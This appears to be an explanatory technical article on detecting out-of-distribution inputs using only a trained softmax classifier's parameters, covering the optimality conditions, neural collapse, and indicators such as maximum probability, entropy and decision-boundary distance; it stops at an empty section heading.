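# Out-of-distribution indicators computed from a trained softmax classifier without any data

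## The softmax classifier and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained classifier does not belong with the data the classifier learned from. A classifier of animal photographs may receive a picture of a lorry, an image from a faulty camera or plain noise, and it will label each of them as an animal because animals are its only possible outputs. Detection methods compute a number for every input and reject the input when the number is too high. Many do this by comparing the input with stored training data. A smaller group uses only the trained network's parameters and the values it computes while making a prediction. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest method in this group, which uses the probability of the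 predicted class. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (Begon and Geurts, 2021) reviewed the existing methods in the group and added several based on the geometry of the network's last layer.

### From input to probabilities

A neural network for classification has two parts. The feature extractor is a long chain of simple operations that turns the input x (for an image, its pixel values) into a list of numbers u, the feature vector. A linear layer follows. For each of the K classes it holds a weight vector w_k, as long as u, and a single number b_k, the bias. From these it computes one score per class, the logit:

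z_k = w_k·u + b_k

The dot product w_k·u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a class tends to get a high logit when the feature vector is long and points the same way as that class's weights.

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

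p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

If three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and their softmax probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of 104, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling the original logits to 8, 2 and 0 doubles those differences, which keeps the same class on top but raises its probability to 99.7%.

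Training compares these probabilities with the correct labels using the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p_y for an input whose true class is y. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 3.07 if the second is. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, computes how the average loss changes with each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters in both parts of the network slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

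Most training runs add a second term to the loss, weight decay, which is a small constant times the sum of the squared parameters. *Supervised machine learning under constraints* (Begon, 2021), the doctoral thesis that extends the paper with Geurts, gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ as the usual constant. Once a network classifies its training inputs correctly, scaling up the last layer lowers the cross-entropy without changing any decision, as doubling the logits did in the example above (from 0.07 to 0.003). Cross-entropy alone would therefore push the weights up without end. Weight decay counters this by adding more to the loss as the weights grow.

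### Inputs from somewhere else

A softmax classifier divides 100% of the probability among the classes it knows, leaving none for the possibility that an input belongs to none of them. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class got an average probability of 91%, higher than the 86% average for real digits that the classifier got wrong.

The same thing happens with photographs. Begon and Geurts trained a DenseNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then tested it on pictures from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. A quarter of the Tiny ImageNet pictures got a winning probability of at least 98.6%, and half got at least 88.8%. These probabilities are useless as measures of certainty, but they can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, because three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test pictures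 got at least 99.7%. Detection only requires that familiar inputs tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones.

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, formalise the test as a mixture in which an unseen label decides which of the two distributions produces each input, and the detector has to recover the label from the input alone. Begon points out that where the two distributions overlap, the OOD distribution can produce an input that the classifier would have handled well, yet a detector gets credit for rejecting it. Begon also considers definitions based on whether ID inputs are common enough around the input, but applying them requires estimating densities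 from data. Experiments therefore use the source of an input as the ground truth, because it is the only one that is easy to obtain.

OOD inputs also differ in kind. Under a semantic shift, the classes change, as with the lorry among the animals. Under a covariate shift, the classes and the probability of each class given the input stay the same, but the frequencies of the inputs change, as when the same animals are photographed mostly at night. Ideally, a detector would flag the lorry and the classifier would still label the night photographs correctly, but a classifier that fails badly on those photographs should reject them too.

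### Indicators and how to grade them

An indicator is a number g(x) computed for one test input x, and a higher value means that x is more likely to be OOD. The classifier's operator picks a threshold t and rejects x when g(x) > t. A lower threshold rejects more OOD inputs but also more valid ones. The right balance depends on the use. In medical diagnosis, for example, it is usually better to repeat a valid examination than to diagnose from irrelevant data. Choosing t in practice is a separate problem, discussed later with the experimental results.

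Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare indicators without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs rejected against the share of ID inputs rejected as the threshold t varies. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher indicator value than a random ID input. For example, if four ID inputs have values 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and three OOD inputs have values 0.04, 0.10 and 0.40, there are twelve pairs to compare. The OOD value 0.04 exceeds two of the ID values, 0.10 exceeds three and 0.40 exceeds all four, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 75%. An indicator that ranks inputs at random has an expected AUROC of 50%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the values, and the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set doesn't affect its expected value.

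FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, which corresponds to one point on the ROC curve. "False positive rate" here treats ID as the positive class, whereas Begon and Geurts treat OOD as positive. A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high FPR95. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from Tiny ImageNet, Liang and colleagues report that the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%.

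### Working without any data

Begon and Geurts assume that the person adding the detector has only the trained network, but can inspect its structure, its parameters and every intermediate value. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) calls this white-box access. Black-box access gives only inputs and outputs, while open-box access also includes the training process or data. The sample-free setting is white-box access without any ID or OOD examples.

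This situation can arise in practice. Many developers release models as they are, and concern about unfamiliar inputs comes up only later. By then the training data may be unavailable because it contains medical or personal records that cannot be shared, is too large to distribute, is being kept from competitors, or has been lost. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives privacy as the motive for a detector computed from the classifier's weights alone.

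Most of the usual tools need data. Without it, one cannot fit a density to ID inputs, or safely retrain or adjust the network, since the effect on its accuracy cannot be measured. One also cannot tune constants, which is a problem for some methods that seem data-free at first. For example, ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, has two constants besides its threshold. They chose these constants by trying ten values of one and 21 of the other on 1,000 held-out OOD images. Begon and Geurts admit ODIN to the sample-free setting only with constants fixed in advance, but such constants still depend partly on the data originally used to tune them.

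Theory has to determine even the sign of an indicator, that is, whether a high value means an input is familiar or unfamiliar. One indicator in the 2021 experiments, which uses statistics from the network's normalisation layers, had an AUROC of about 23% on photographs of scenes. Reversing its sign would have raised this to about 77%, but nobody can know that it needs reversing without examples.

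Methods that keep training features do not have these problems. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses a small labelled in-distribution set to build a prototype of each class at several layers, and chooses its threshold on a validation set. Wang and colleagues describe other methods that find the main directions of variation in the training features and measure how much of a new feature vector cannot be reconstructed from them.

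### What an ideal indicator would compute

Write p_ID(x) and p_OOD(x) for the two densities, which measure how concentrated ID and OOD inputs are around x. If a share π of all incoming inputs is OOD, the probability that a given x is OOD is

π p_OOD(x) / (π p_OOD(x) + (1 − π) p_ID(x))

For any fixed π, this expression depends on x only through the ratio p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x), and it increases with that ratio. The ratio is therefore the ideal indicator, and π and how serious each type of error is affect only the best threshold. For example, if one input in a hundred is OOD, an input is equally likely to be OOD or ID when the ratio is 99.

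In the sample-free setting, p_OOD is unknown, and it usually cannot be known before deployment. A common fallback is to assume it is uniform, which is at least possible for images because their pixel values lie in a fixed range. The ideal indicator then becomes 1/p_ID(x), so approximating it without data requires a trained classifier to contain information about the density of its training distribution.

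Begon argues that it should. At any x, the average cross-entropy is smallest when the softmax probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes given x, the class posteriors, so a good classifier approximates them. By Bayes' rule,

P(k | x) = p(x | k) P(k) / p_ID(x), where p_ID(x) = p(x | 1) P(1) + … + p(x | K) P(K)

Here p(x | k) is the density of inputs within class k, and P(k) is how common the class is. The class densities appear in the numerator, and the ID density p_ID(x) is the denominator. Begon concludes that a classifier that computes the left-hand side correctly must contain traces of p_ID(x).

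"Must" is too strong, because the division can remove the input density, which is the quantity of interest. Any set of posteriors P(k | x) is compatible with any input density, because Bayes' rule gives class densities that fit both. Begon's own definition of covariate shift describes this situation, in which the input density changes while the posteriors stay the same.

Even an ideal classifier's probabilities can fail to show whether an input is unusual. Suppose x is a single number and two equally common classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and +1. The posterior probability of the second class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 10 this is within about two parts in a billion of 1, yet the ID density there is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.24 at x = 0. Now suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −20 and 20 and the classes keep the same posteriors. The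 ideal classifier is unchanged over that range, but x = 10 is now as likely as any other value in it. No function of the ideal probabilities can therefore distinguish the two cases. In the first case, one minus the largest probability ranks inputs exactly backwards, because it is highest at x = 0, where ID inputs are densest, and falls on both sides along with the density.

The bell curves in this example overlap heavily, whereas a good network learns features that separate the classes. If we move the centres to −5 and +5, the density at the midpoint x = 0 is only about 10⁻⁶, and the evenly split probabilities there correctly flag the input as unfamiliar. At x = 20, far outside both classes, the density is still negligible, but the classifier is still almost certain of its prediction, so the probabilities don't flag the input.

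For inputs that the training distribution could never produce, p_ID(x) is zero and Bayes' rule becomes 0/0, so a perfect classifier could output anything. A real network's output on such inputs depends on how it extrapolates. The softmax probabilities may therefore help identify unfamiliar inputs, but the argument doesn't guarantee it. White-box access also gives the length and direction of the feature vector and the common height of the logits, which the softmax discards. Bayes' rule doesn't constrain these quantities. If they carry information about familiar inputs, it is because training shaped them on such inputs, and the place to look for that information is in the conditions that hold at the minimum of the training loss.

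## What the optimality conditions say about training inputs

The gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum. This optimality condition gives one equation per parameter, and together the equations link the trained parameters to the training inputs. The equations for the last layer are simple enough to work out by hand.

### The gradient at the logits

For a training example of true class y, substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy −ln p_y gives

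loss = −z_y + ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of exponentials, which is p_k. The term −z_y contributes −1 if k is the true class and nothing otherwise. If y_k stands for the target, equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, then

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

In the earlier example, the logits are 4, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). If the second is correct, it is (0.936, −0.953, 0.017). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others, each in proportion to its error. The gradient's entries always sum to zero because the probabilities and the targets both sum to one.

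Since z_k = w_k·u + b_k, the chain rule carries this error back to the last layer:

gradient on w_k: (p_k − y_k) u
gradient on b_k: p_k − y_k
gradient on u: (p_1 − y_1) w_1 + … + (p_K − y_K) w_K

The gradient on u then passes backwards through the feature extractor, where each layer multiplies it by a matrix of that layer's derivatives. An example whose probabilities match its target exactly therefore has zero gradient on every parameter in the network. Conversely, a zero gradient on the last layer's biases means that the probabilities match the target. In the earlier layers, however, the gradient can be zero without such a match, because one of those matrices can map it to zero. Begon and Geurts argue that this doesn't happen in a network that performs well, because such a matrix would not help bring the later layers to their optimum and would suggest that training had got stuck.

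### Class weights as sums over training inputs

Suppose training minimises the average cross-entropy over n examples plus (λ/2)(‖w_1‖² + … + ‖w_K‖²), where λ sets the strength of weight decay and the factor of one half only tidies the derivative. Setting the gradient on w_k to zero gives

(1/n) Σ_i (p_ik − y_ik) u_i + λ w_k = 0

and therefore

w_k = (1/(λn)) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) u_i

Here u_i is the feature vector of training example i, and p_ik and y_ik are its predicted probability and target for class k. An example of class k enters the sum with coefficient 1 − p_ik. Every other example enters with coefficient −p_ik, where p_ik is the probability the network wrongly assigns to class k. Examples that the network fits well contribute almost nothing, so the sum comes mostly from those it fits badly. Some error must remain at the optimum, because a perfect fit would make all the weights zero,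 and a classifier with zero weights could not fit the examples.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, published this result in order to trace predictions back to training examples. (Their penalty lacks the factor of one half, so their formula has 2λn where this one has λn.) It holds at any stationary point, meaning any point where the gradient is zero, and not just at the global minimum. It also requires weight decay on the last layer only. Taking the dot product with the feature vector u of a test input turns it into a formula for the logit:

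z_k = b_k + (1/(λn)) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) (u_i·u)

The logit for class k is a weighted sum of similarities between the test input and every training input. Training examples of class k raise it when they resemble the test input, and similar examples of other classes lower it. Yeh and colleagues examined a case in which a network labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that lowered the antelope logit most showed antelopes next to other animals and carried the other animal's label.

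A sample-free detector thus has some access to the training data, since comparing u with w_k compares it with all the training features at once. But each w_k keeps only a weighted sum of those features. In a ten-class network, ten vectors summarise tens of thousands of examples, and many different training sets would produce the same ten. The dot product is also an odd measure of similarity because it grows with the length of u. A vector that points the same way as a training feature but is twice as long counts as twice as similar to that feature as the feature is to itself. And because the coefficients are errors, difficult examples contribute far more to the sum than typical ones. Yeh and colleagues used this to find wrong labels after flipping 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures. Checking the examples with the largest coefficients first found the wrong labels about as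 quickly as using influence functions, an established method of estimating how much each example affects the loss.

The signs of the weights also fit the formula. Most modern image networks end their feature extractor with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature is negative. Negative entries in w_k can then come only from examples of other classes. Between 57% and 64% of the entries were negative in the networks that Begon and Geurts trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

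The formula is exact only at an exact stationary point, and ordinary training stops short of one, so Yeh and colleagues recommend finishing the last layer with a more precise optimiser. They took a VGG-16 image network already trained on CIFAR-10 and refitted its last layer with weight decay to reproduce the network's own outputs. The probabilities they then computed from the sum over training examples had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual probabilities on both training and test images. Refitting requires the training inputs, so someone who has only the network cannot refit the layer or measure how far the released weights are from satisfying the formula.

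### The class weights add up to zero

Adding the weight formula over all K classes gives another result. For each training example, the targets add up to one and so do the probabilities, so the coefficients y_ik − p_ik add up to zero. Hence

w_1 + … + w_K = 0

The condition that the class weight vectors sum to zero doesn't depend on reaching the optimum precisely. At every step of gradient descent, the cross-entropy part of the update adds up to zero over the classes, so it doesn't change the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay shrinks that sum toward zero by a constant factor per step at a fixed learning rate.

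Begon and Geurts reach the same conclusion less formally, from the fact that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Their measurements agree with it. In their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the average of the class weight vectors had a length between 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the average bias was even smaller, while the logit of the predicted class averaged between 10 and 14.

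The logits therefore sum to almost zero for any input, familiar or not. Their mean, which the softmax discards, carries no information in such a network. Apart from rounding errors, one could recover every logit by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting their average. The logits can still rank inputs differently from the largest probability, but they contain the same information as the probabilities, and only the feature vector contains more.

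### Without weight decay there is no optimum

The factor 1/λ in the weight formula is a warning about what happens when λ is zero. Suppose that some set of weights v_1, …, v_K classifies every training example correctly, given the current features. The training data are then linearly separable. Moving the actual weights slightly in the direction of the v_k changes the loss of an example of class y at the rate

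Σ_k (p_k − y_k) (v_k·u) = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (v_k·u − v_y·u)

Every term on the right is negative, because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero and v_y·u is the largest of the scores. The loss can therefore always fall further, and no finite weights make the gradient zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes instead. For almost all separable datasets with fixed features, the weights after t steps are

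w_k(t) = ŵ_k ln t + a bounded remainder

The ŵ_k are the smallest weights for which the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1 on all training examples, which is the solution of a multi-class support vector machine. The direction of the weights converges while their length grows without limit, but very slowly, with each doubling of the training time adding about the same amount. This limiting direction is specific to gradient descent, and Adam, another common training procedure, reached a different one in the paper's test.

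In a deep network the features move as well, so the theorem applies to the last layer only once they have stopped changing. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and saw the same pattern:

| Epoch | Length of the weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
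| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Weight decay makes the optimum finite, but the strength of the decay then determines the scale. Consider two equally common classes with a single feature, which equals +1 for every input of one class and −1 for every input of the other. By symmetry the class weights are w and −w, and the weight formula reduces to

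λw = 1/(1 + e^(2w))

With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ the solution is w ≈ 3.2, and the classifier gives each training input a probability of 99.84%. Making λ ten times smaller raises w to about 4.2 and the probability to 99.98%. With λ = 0 there is no solution. The data and the decisions are the same in every case, so a logit of 10 or a confidence of 99.9% has no fixed meaning across networks. This makes it hard to choose a rejection threshold without data.

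### The idealised optimum

So far the features have been given, but training shapes them as well. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked which features and weights together minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared weights. They assume that the K classes are equally common, that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, that the class means all have the same fixed length, and that the feature vector has at least K − 1 entries. The optimum then has these properties:

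- All class weight vectors have the same length, and the biases are zero.
- The cosine of the angle between any two class weight vectors is −1/(K − 1).
- The mean feature vector of each class points in the same direction as that class's weights.
- The features of a class have almost no spread around their mean.

The value −1/(K − 1) follows from the sum of the weights. If K vectors have length c and every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of their sum is Kc² + K(K − 1)c² × cosine. A squared length can't be negative, so the cosine is at least −1/(K − 1), and it equals that value when the vectors add up to zero. In that case, two class vectors point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, ten are about 96° apart, and a thousand are very nearly at right angles. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

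Pearce and colleagues' argument relies in places on symmetry and on an approximate formula for passing a normal distribution through the softmax. Other authors have proved a stronger version using the unconstrained features model, which treats the feature vector of every training example as a free variable, as if the feature extractor could produce any output. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, showed that, for cross-entropy with weight decay, the only global minima in this model are simplex equiangular tight frames. Every other stationary point is a saddle with a downhill direction, so a training method that escapes saddles will reach the ideal arrangement. According to *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022), this description of the global minima holds for any strengths of weight decay,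 provided the feature vector has at least K entries. For exactly K entries, *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) gives a solution in which the bias is zero unless it is exempt from weight decay.

A real network's features aren't free variables, and similar images of different classes may be hard to separate. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) removed the assumption that features are free for two common families of networks. They proved that the global optima of these networks have approximately the ideal arrangement, and that the approximation improves with depth. Training may not find these optima.

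Trained networks do move towards this state. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets with equally common classes. They kept training long after the networks had classified practically all the training images correctly, and gave the name neural collapse to four things that happened together:

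- The features of each class shrank towards their class mean.
- After subtracting the global mean of all features, the class means approached a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- The class weight vectors approached these centred means, up to a common scale.
- The classifier's decision came to agree with choosing the class whose mean feature vector is nearest.

(Model collapse is unrelated. As *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains, it is the failure of generative models caught in a loop of training on their own output.)

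Pearce and colleagues also inspected the last layers of trained networks and found small biases, weight vectors of similar length, and cosines between those vectors close to −1/(K − 1). The match was looser with many classes. Related classes, such as dog breeds, tended to have weights that pointed in somewhat similar directions.

The subtraction of the global mean matters for anyone who has only the network. Suppose the features are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, and suppose each class's weights pointed exactly along its features. All the weights would then be non-negative, and since they add up to zero, they would all have to be zero. Perfect alignment between raw features and class weights is therefore impossible in a ReLU network. The weight formula gives the correct version. If every training example of a collapsed network assigns the same probability q to each wrong class, the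 formula becomes

w_k = (q/λ) (m_k − m)

where m_k is the mean feature vector of class k and m is the global mean. The weights align with the centred class means, but m is an average over training data that a sample-free detector doesn't have.

The size of this effect depends on the angles between the class means. If the means have equal length and every pair has the same cosine r, the cosine between a class mean and its class weights is √((1 − r)(1 − 1/K)). Non-negative vectors can be at most 90° apart, so r is at least zero, and with ten classes the cosine between mean and weights is at most about 0.95. In the DenseNet that Begon and Geurts trained on CIFAR-10, the median cosine between the features of a test image and the weights of its predicted class was only 0.69. Class means with a pairwise cosine of just under 0.5 would be enough to explain this. Differences between training and test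 images may also contribute, and so may the random flipping and cropping of training images, which Begon and Geurts used but Papyan and colleagues did not.

### From training conditions to indicators

Begon and Geurts base most of their indicators on the argument that a deployed network should be well trained, so ID inputs should have a small loss gradient. The gradient is small when the probabilities are close to the targets, so they treat an input that departs from this pattern as suspect. The argument goes from the training set as a whole to single training inputs, then to new ID inputs, and then to OOD inputs. The optimality condition alone doesn't justify any of these steps.

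The condition requires the average gradient over the training examples to be zero, but the individual gradients can still be large. If two training examples have the same features u but different labels, the best a two-class network can do is give each label 50%. Their gradients on w_1 are then −0.5u and 0.5u, which cancel. In a more extreme case, a network with every parameter set to zero gives all classes the same probability. With balanced classes it satisfies every optimality condition exactly, although its loss with ten classes is 2.30, the same as for guessing. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, stationary points like this one are saddles that training can leave, but the condition doesn't exclude them.

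Low loss makes the gradient small for a single example. The error on the true class is 1 − p_y, which equals 1 − e^(−loss) and so is always smaller than the loss. An example with a loss of 0.07 has an error of less than 0.07, whether or not the network is at an optimum. Begon and Geurts accept that their "optimality-based" indicators also need the network to perform well. They cite as evidence the lower AUROCs of their CIFAR-100 networks, which classify about 77% of test images correctly, compared with 94% for CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50 tested on photographs of house numbers, the AUROC of the maximum probability was 91.9% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 76.7% with CIFAR-100. The comparison fits their explanation but can't confirm it, because the two tasks also differ in the number of classes and in how similar those classes are.

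A low training loss must then carry over to new ID inputs, but the table of Soudry and colleagues is discouraging. Between epochs 50 and 4000, the training loss fell by a factor of more than 3,000, while the validation loss more than doubled. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% over the same period, but the loss on each image that the network still got wrong grew with the weights, and this outweighed the improvement on the others. Accuracy on new inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a low average loss on them. The indicators can tolerate this to some extent, because the AUROC depends on how inputs rank, and a minority of misclassified ID inputs can lower it only by a limited amount.

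The geometry, too, carries over imperfectly to new inputs. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), which introduced the free-feature model, notes that collapse helps the classifier on new inputs if the feature extractor generalises. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the collapse of the training features did not extend to the test features. In several other settings, stronger collapse on the training set coincided with worse test performance. The features of new ID inputs should therefore spread considerably around the class means, even when those of the training inputs lie almost exactly on them.

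Nothing in the training procedure supports the remaining step, that OOD inputs will violate the conditions that ID inputs satisfy, because the loss contains no term for inputs outside the training set. Begon and Geurts acknowledge this when they explain that they look for quantities that are low on ID inputs because the OOD distribution is unknown. In the two-class example with features +1 and −1, an input with feature value 3, which never occurred in training, gets a probability within a few billionths of 1. It therefore meets the condition that p is close to a valid target far better than any training input does.

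Pearce and colleagues discuss a general form of this failure, in which multiplying an input to a ReLU network by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 100% as one likes. They consider it a minor concern for images because pixel values have an upper limit. They expect OOD inputs to violate the conditions in practice because a deep network learns to extract only the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those patterns in the usual strength and combination, so its features tend to be shorter and less well aligned with any class.

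To test this, they trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then fed it over 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained recognisable parts of that digit. This supports the explanation for random noise, where digit-like patterns are rare. Photographs of other objects are a harder test because they share edges, textures and shapes with the training images.

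Pearce and colleagues then measured what goes wrong on such images, using a ResNet-18 trained on each of five datasets and tested against the other four. The entropy of the probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%. A density model fitted to the training features reached 92.6%, and they attribute the 4.2-point difference to OOD inputs that land in confident regions away from the training features. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where an OOD input and a training input have practically the same feature vector. The 7.4 points may be an overestimate, because the calculation relies on the density model being accurate. Where the overlap is real, the OOD input satisfies every last-layer condition as well as the training input, and no function of u can separate the two.

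## Maximum probability, entropy and the size of the loss gradient

The loss on a test input depends on its true class, which is unknown when the network is in use. But one can check whether the probabilities are close to some valid target, with one entry near 1 and the rest near 0, without knowing which entry ought to be the large one. Two simple indicators do so:

MP = 1 − max_k p_k
H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

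MP and the entropy H are both zero when one class has all the probability, and both are largest when every class has probability 1/K. MP therefore ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/K, and H from 0 to ln K. Their upper limits are 0.9 and 2.30 for ten classes, and 0.999 and 6.91 for a thousand. The logits 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give MP = 0.064 and H = 0.27.

Each indicator also estimates the loss, which cannot be computed without the true label. If the predicted class is correct, the cross-entropy is −ln(1 − MP), which ranks inputs in the same order as MP. H is the average cross-entropy over labels drawn from the network's probabilities, so it equals the expected loss if those probabilities are right. Both estimates are low when the network is confident, even if it is wrong. If the network gives 99.9% to the wrong class, the actual loss is at least 6.9, but MP is 0.001.

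### Closeness to decision boundaries

Let k be the predicted class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_k) and rearranging gives

MP / (1 − MP) = Σ_{j≠k} e^(−(z_k − z_j))

MP therefore depends only on the gaps between the winning logit and the others, and so does H, since the gaps determine all the probabilities. These gaps correspond to distances in feature space. The boundary between classes k and j consists of the feature vectors for which the two logits are equal. It is a flat surface at right angles to w_k − w_j, and each unit of movement straight towards it reduces the gap by ‖w_k − w_j‖. The distance from u to this boundary is therefore

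d_j = (z_k − z_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖

In the idealised optimum, where all class weights have length c and are equally spaced, ‖w_k − w_j‖ is c√(2K/(K − 1)) for every pair. MP then depends only on c and the distances to the K − 1 boundaries. The nearest boundaries matter most because each boundary's term in the sum shrinks exponentially with distance. In the example, the gaps of 3 and 4 contribute 0.050 and 0.018 to the sum.

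Roughly speaking, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs therefore catches an OOD input only if its features lie closer to a boundary than those of 95% of ID inputs. Pearce and colleagues derived an approximation to the region where OOD inputs are caught and showed that equally spaced class weights make it as large as possible. To test whether the spacing matters in practice, they froze the last layer of a small network in several arrangements and trained the rest on three classes of handwritten digits. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only equally spaced weights and freely trained weights gave a high AUROC with pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the boundaries are well placed for detection.

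*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) introduces fDBD, which averages the distances d_j over all classes except the predicted one and divides the result by the distance between u and the mean feature vector of the training set. It rejects inputs with a low ratio. Each d_j is a lower bound on the size of the change to u needed to make the network predict class j, because a third class may score higher than both k and j just across the boundary between them. The bound is exact for the nearest boundary, and Liu and Qin measured an error of less than 1.5% overall.

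The last layer's weights and biases are enough to compute every d_j, so only the division needs training data. Liu and Qin introduced it because the distances to the boundaries tend to grow as features move away from the training mean. An OOD input far from the mean can therefore be as far from the boundaries as an ID input near it, and dividing makes the two comparable. They measured the effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with four sets of OOD images:

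| AUROC (%) | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to boundaries | 90.5 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 86.8 |
| Distance from training mean | 47.8 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 41.9 |
| fDBD (their ratio) | 93.7 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 92.1 |

The part of fDBD that needs no data averages 86.5%, against 89.3% for the full detector. Liu and Qin quote an average of 82.0% for the maximum probability (MP) from an earlier study, so most of fDBD's advantage over MP seems to come from the boundary distances. When they averaged over only the nearest boundaries, performance improved as they added more distant ones, to which MP gives almost no weight.

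In the idealised geometry, the average distance ranks inputs exactly as the largest logit, z_k, does. This is because the logits add up to zero, so the average gap between z_k and the others is z_k · K/(K − 1), and all the gaps are divided by the same length.

### Where entropy and maximum probability part

With two classes, H is an increasing function of MP, so the two indicators always rank inputs identically. With more classes, H also depends on how the losing classes share what is left:

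H = h(MP) + MP · H_rest

Here h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes, and H_rest is the entropy of the losing probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one. H_rest is zero if one losing class has the whole remainder and ln(K − 1) if all of them share it equally. Three cases with ten classes show the effect:

| Winning class | Losing classes | MP | H |
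|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 on one class | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.044 on each of nine | 0.4 | 1.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.033 on each of nine | 0.3 | 1.27 |

MP is the same for the two inputs with a winning probability of 0.6, while H is much higher for the one whose remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. The two indicators also rank the inputs in the top and bottom rows in opposite orders.

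Begon and Geurts expect such disagreements to be limited. If the losing classes always share the remaining probability equally, H_rest is constant and H depends only on MP. They argue that training makes the shares more equal, because the loss gradient on a wrong class equals its probability, so the most probable wrong class gets the strongest correction. The shares remain unequal where classes resemble each other. For example, a classifier shown a picture of a cat will usually give more probability to dog than to lorry.

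The measured differences between MP and H are small. In the five-dataset experiments of Pearce and colleagues, MP's average AUROC was 87.7%, 0.7 points below H's, and the largest difference was two points, on CIFAR-100. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports similarly small differences for CIFAR-10 networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. H had an AUROC of 86.2% and MP 86.1% against CIFAR-100 pictures, and they had 88.4% and 88.2% against photographs of house numbers. Retraining the network from a different random start changed the AUROC far more, with a standard deviation of over three points on the house numbers. Some runs confidently labelled digits that look like none of the ten classes, and entropy doesn't help detect those. On CIFAR-100, Begon and Geurts found H better than MP for one network and mostly worse for another.

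### Generalised entropy

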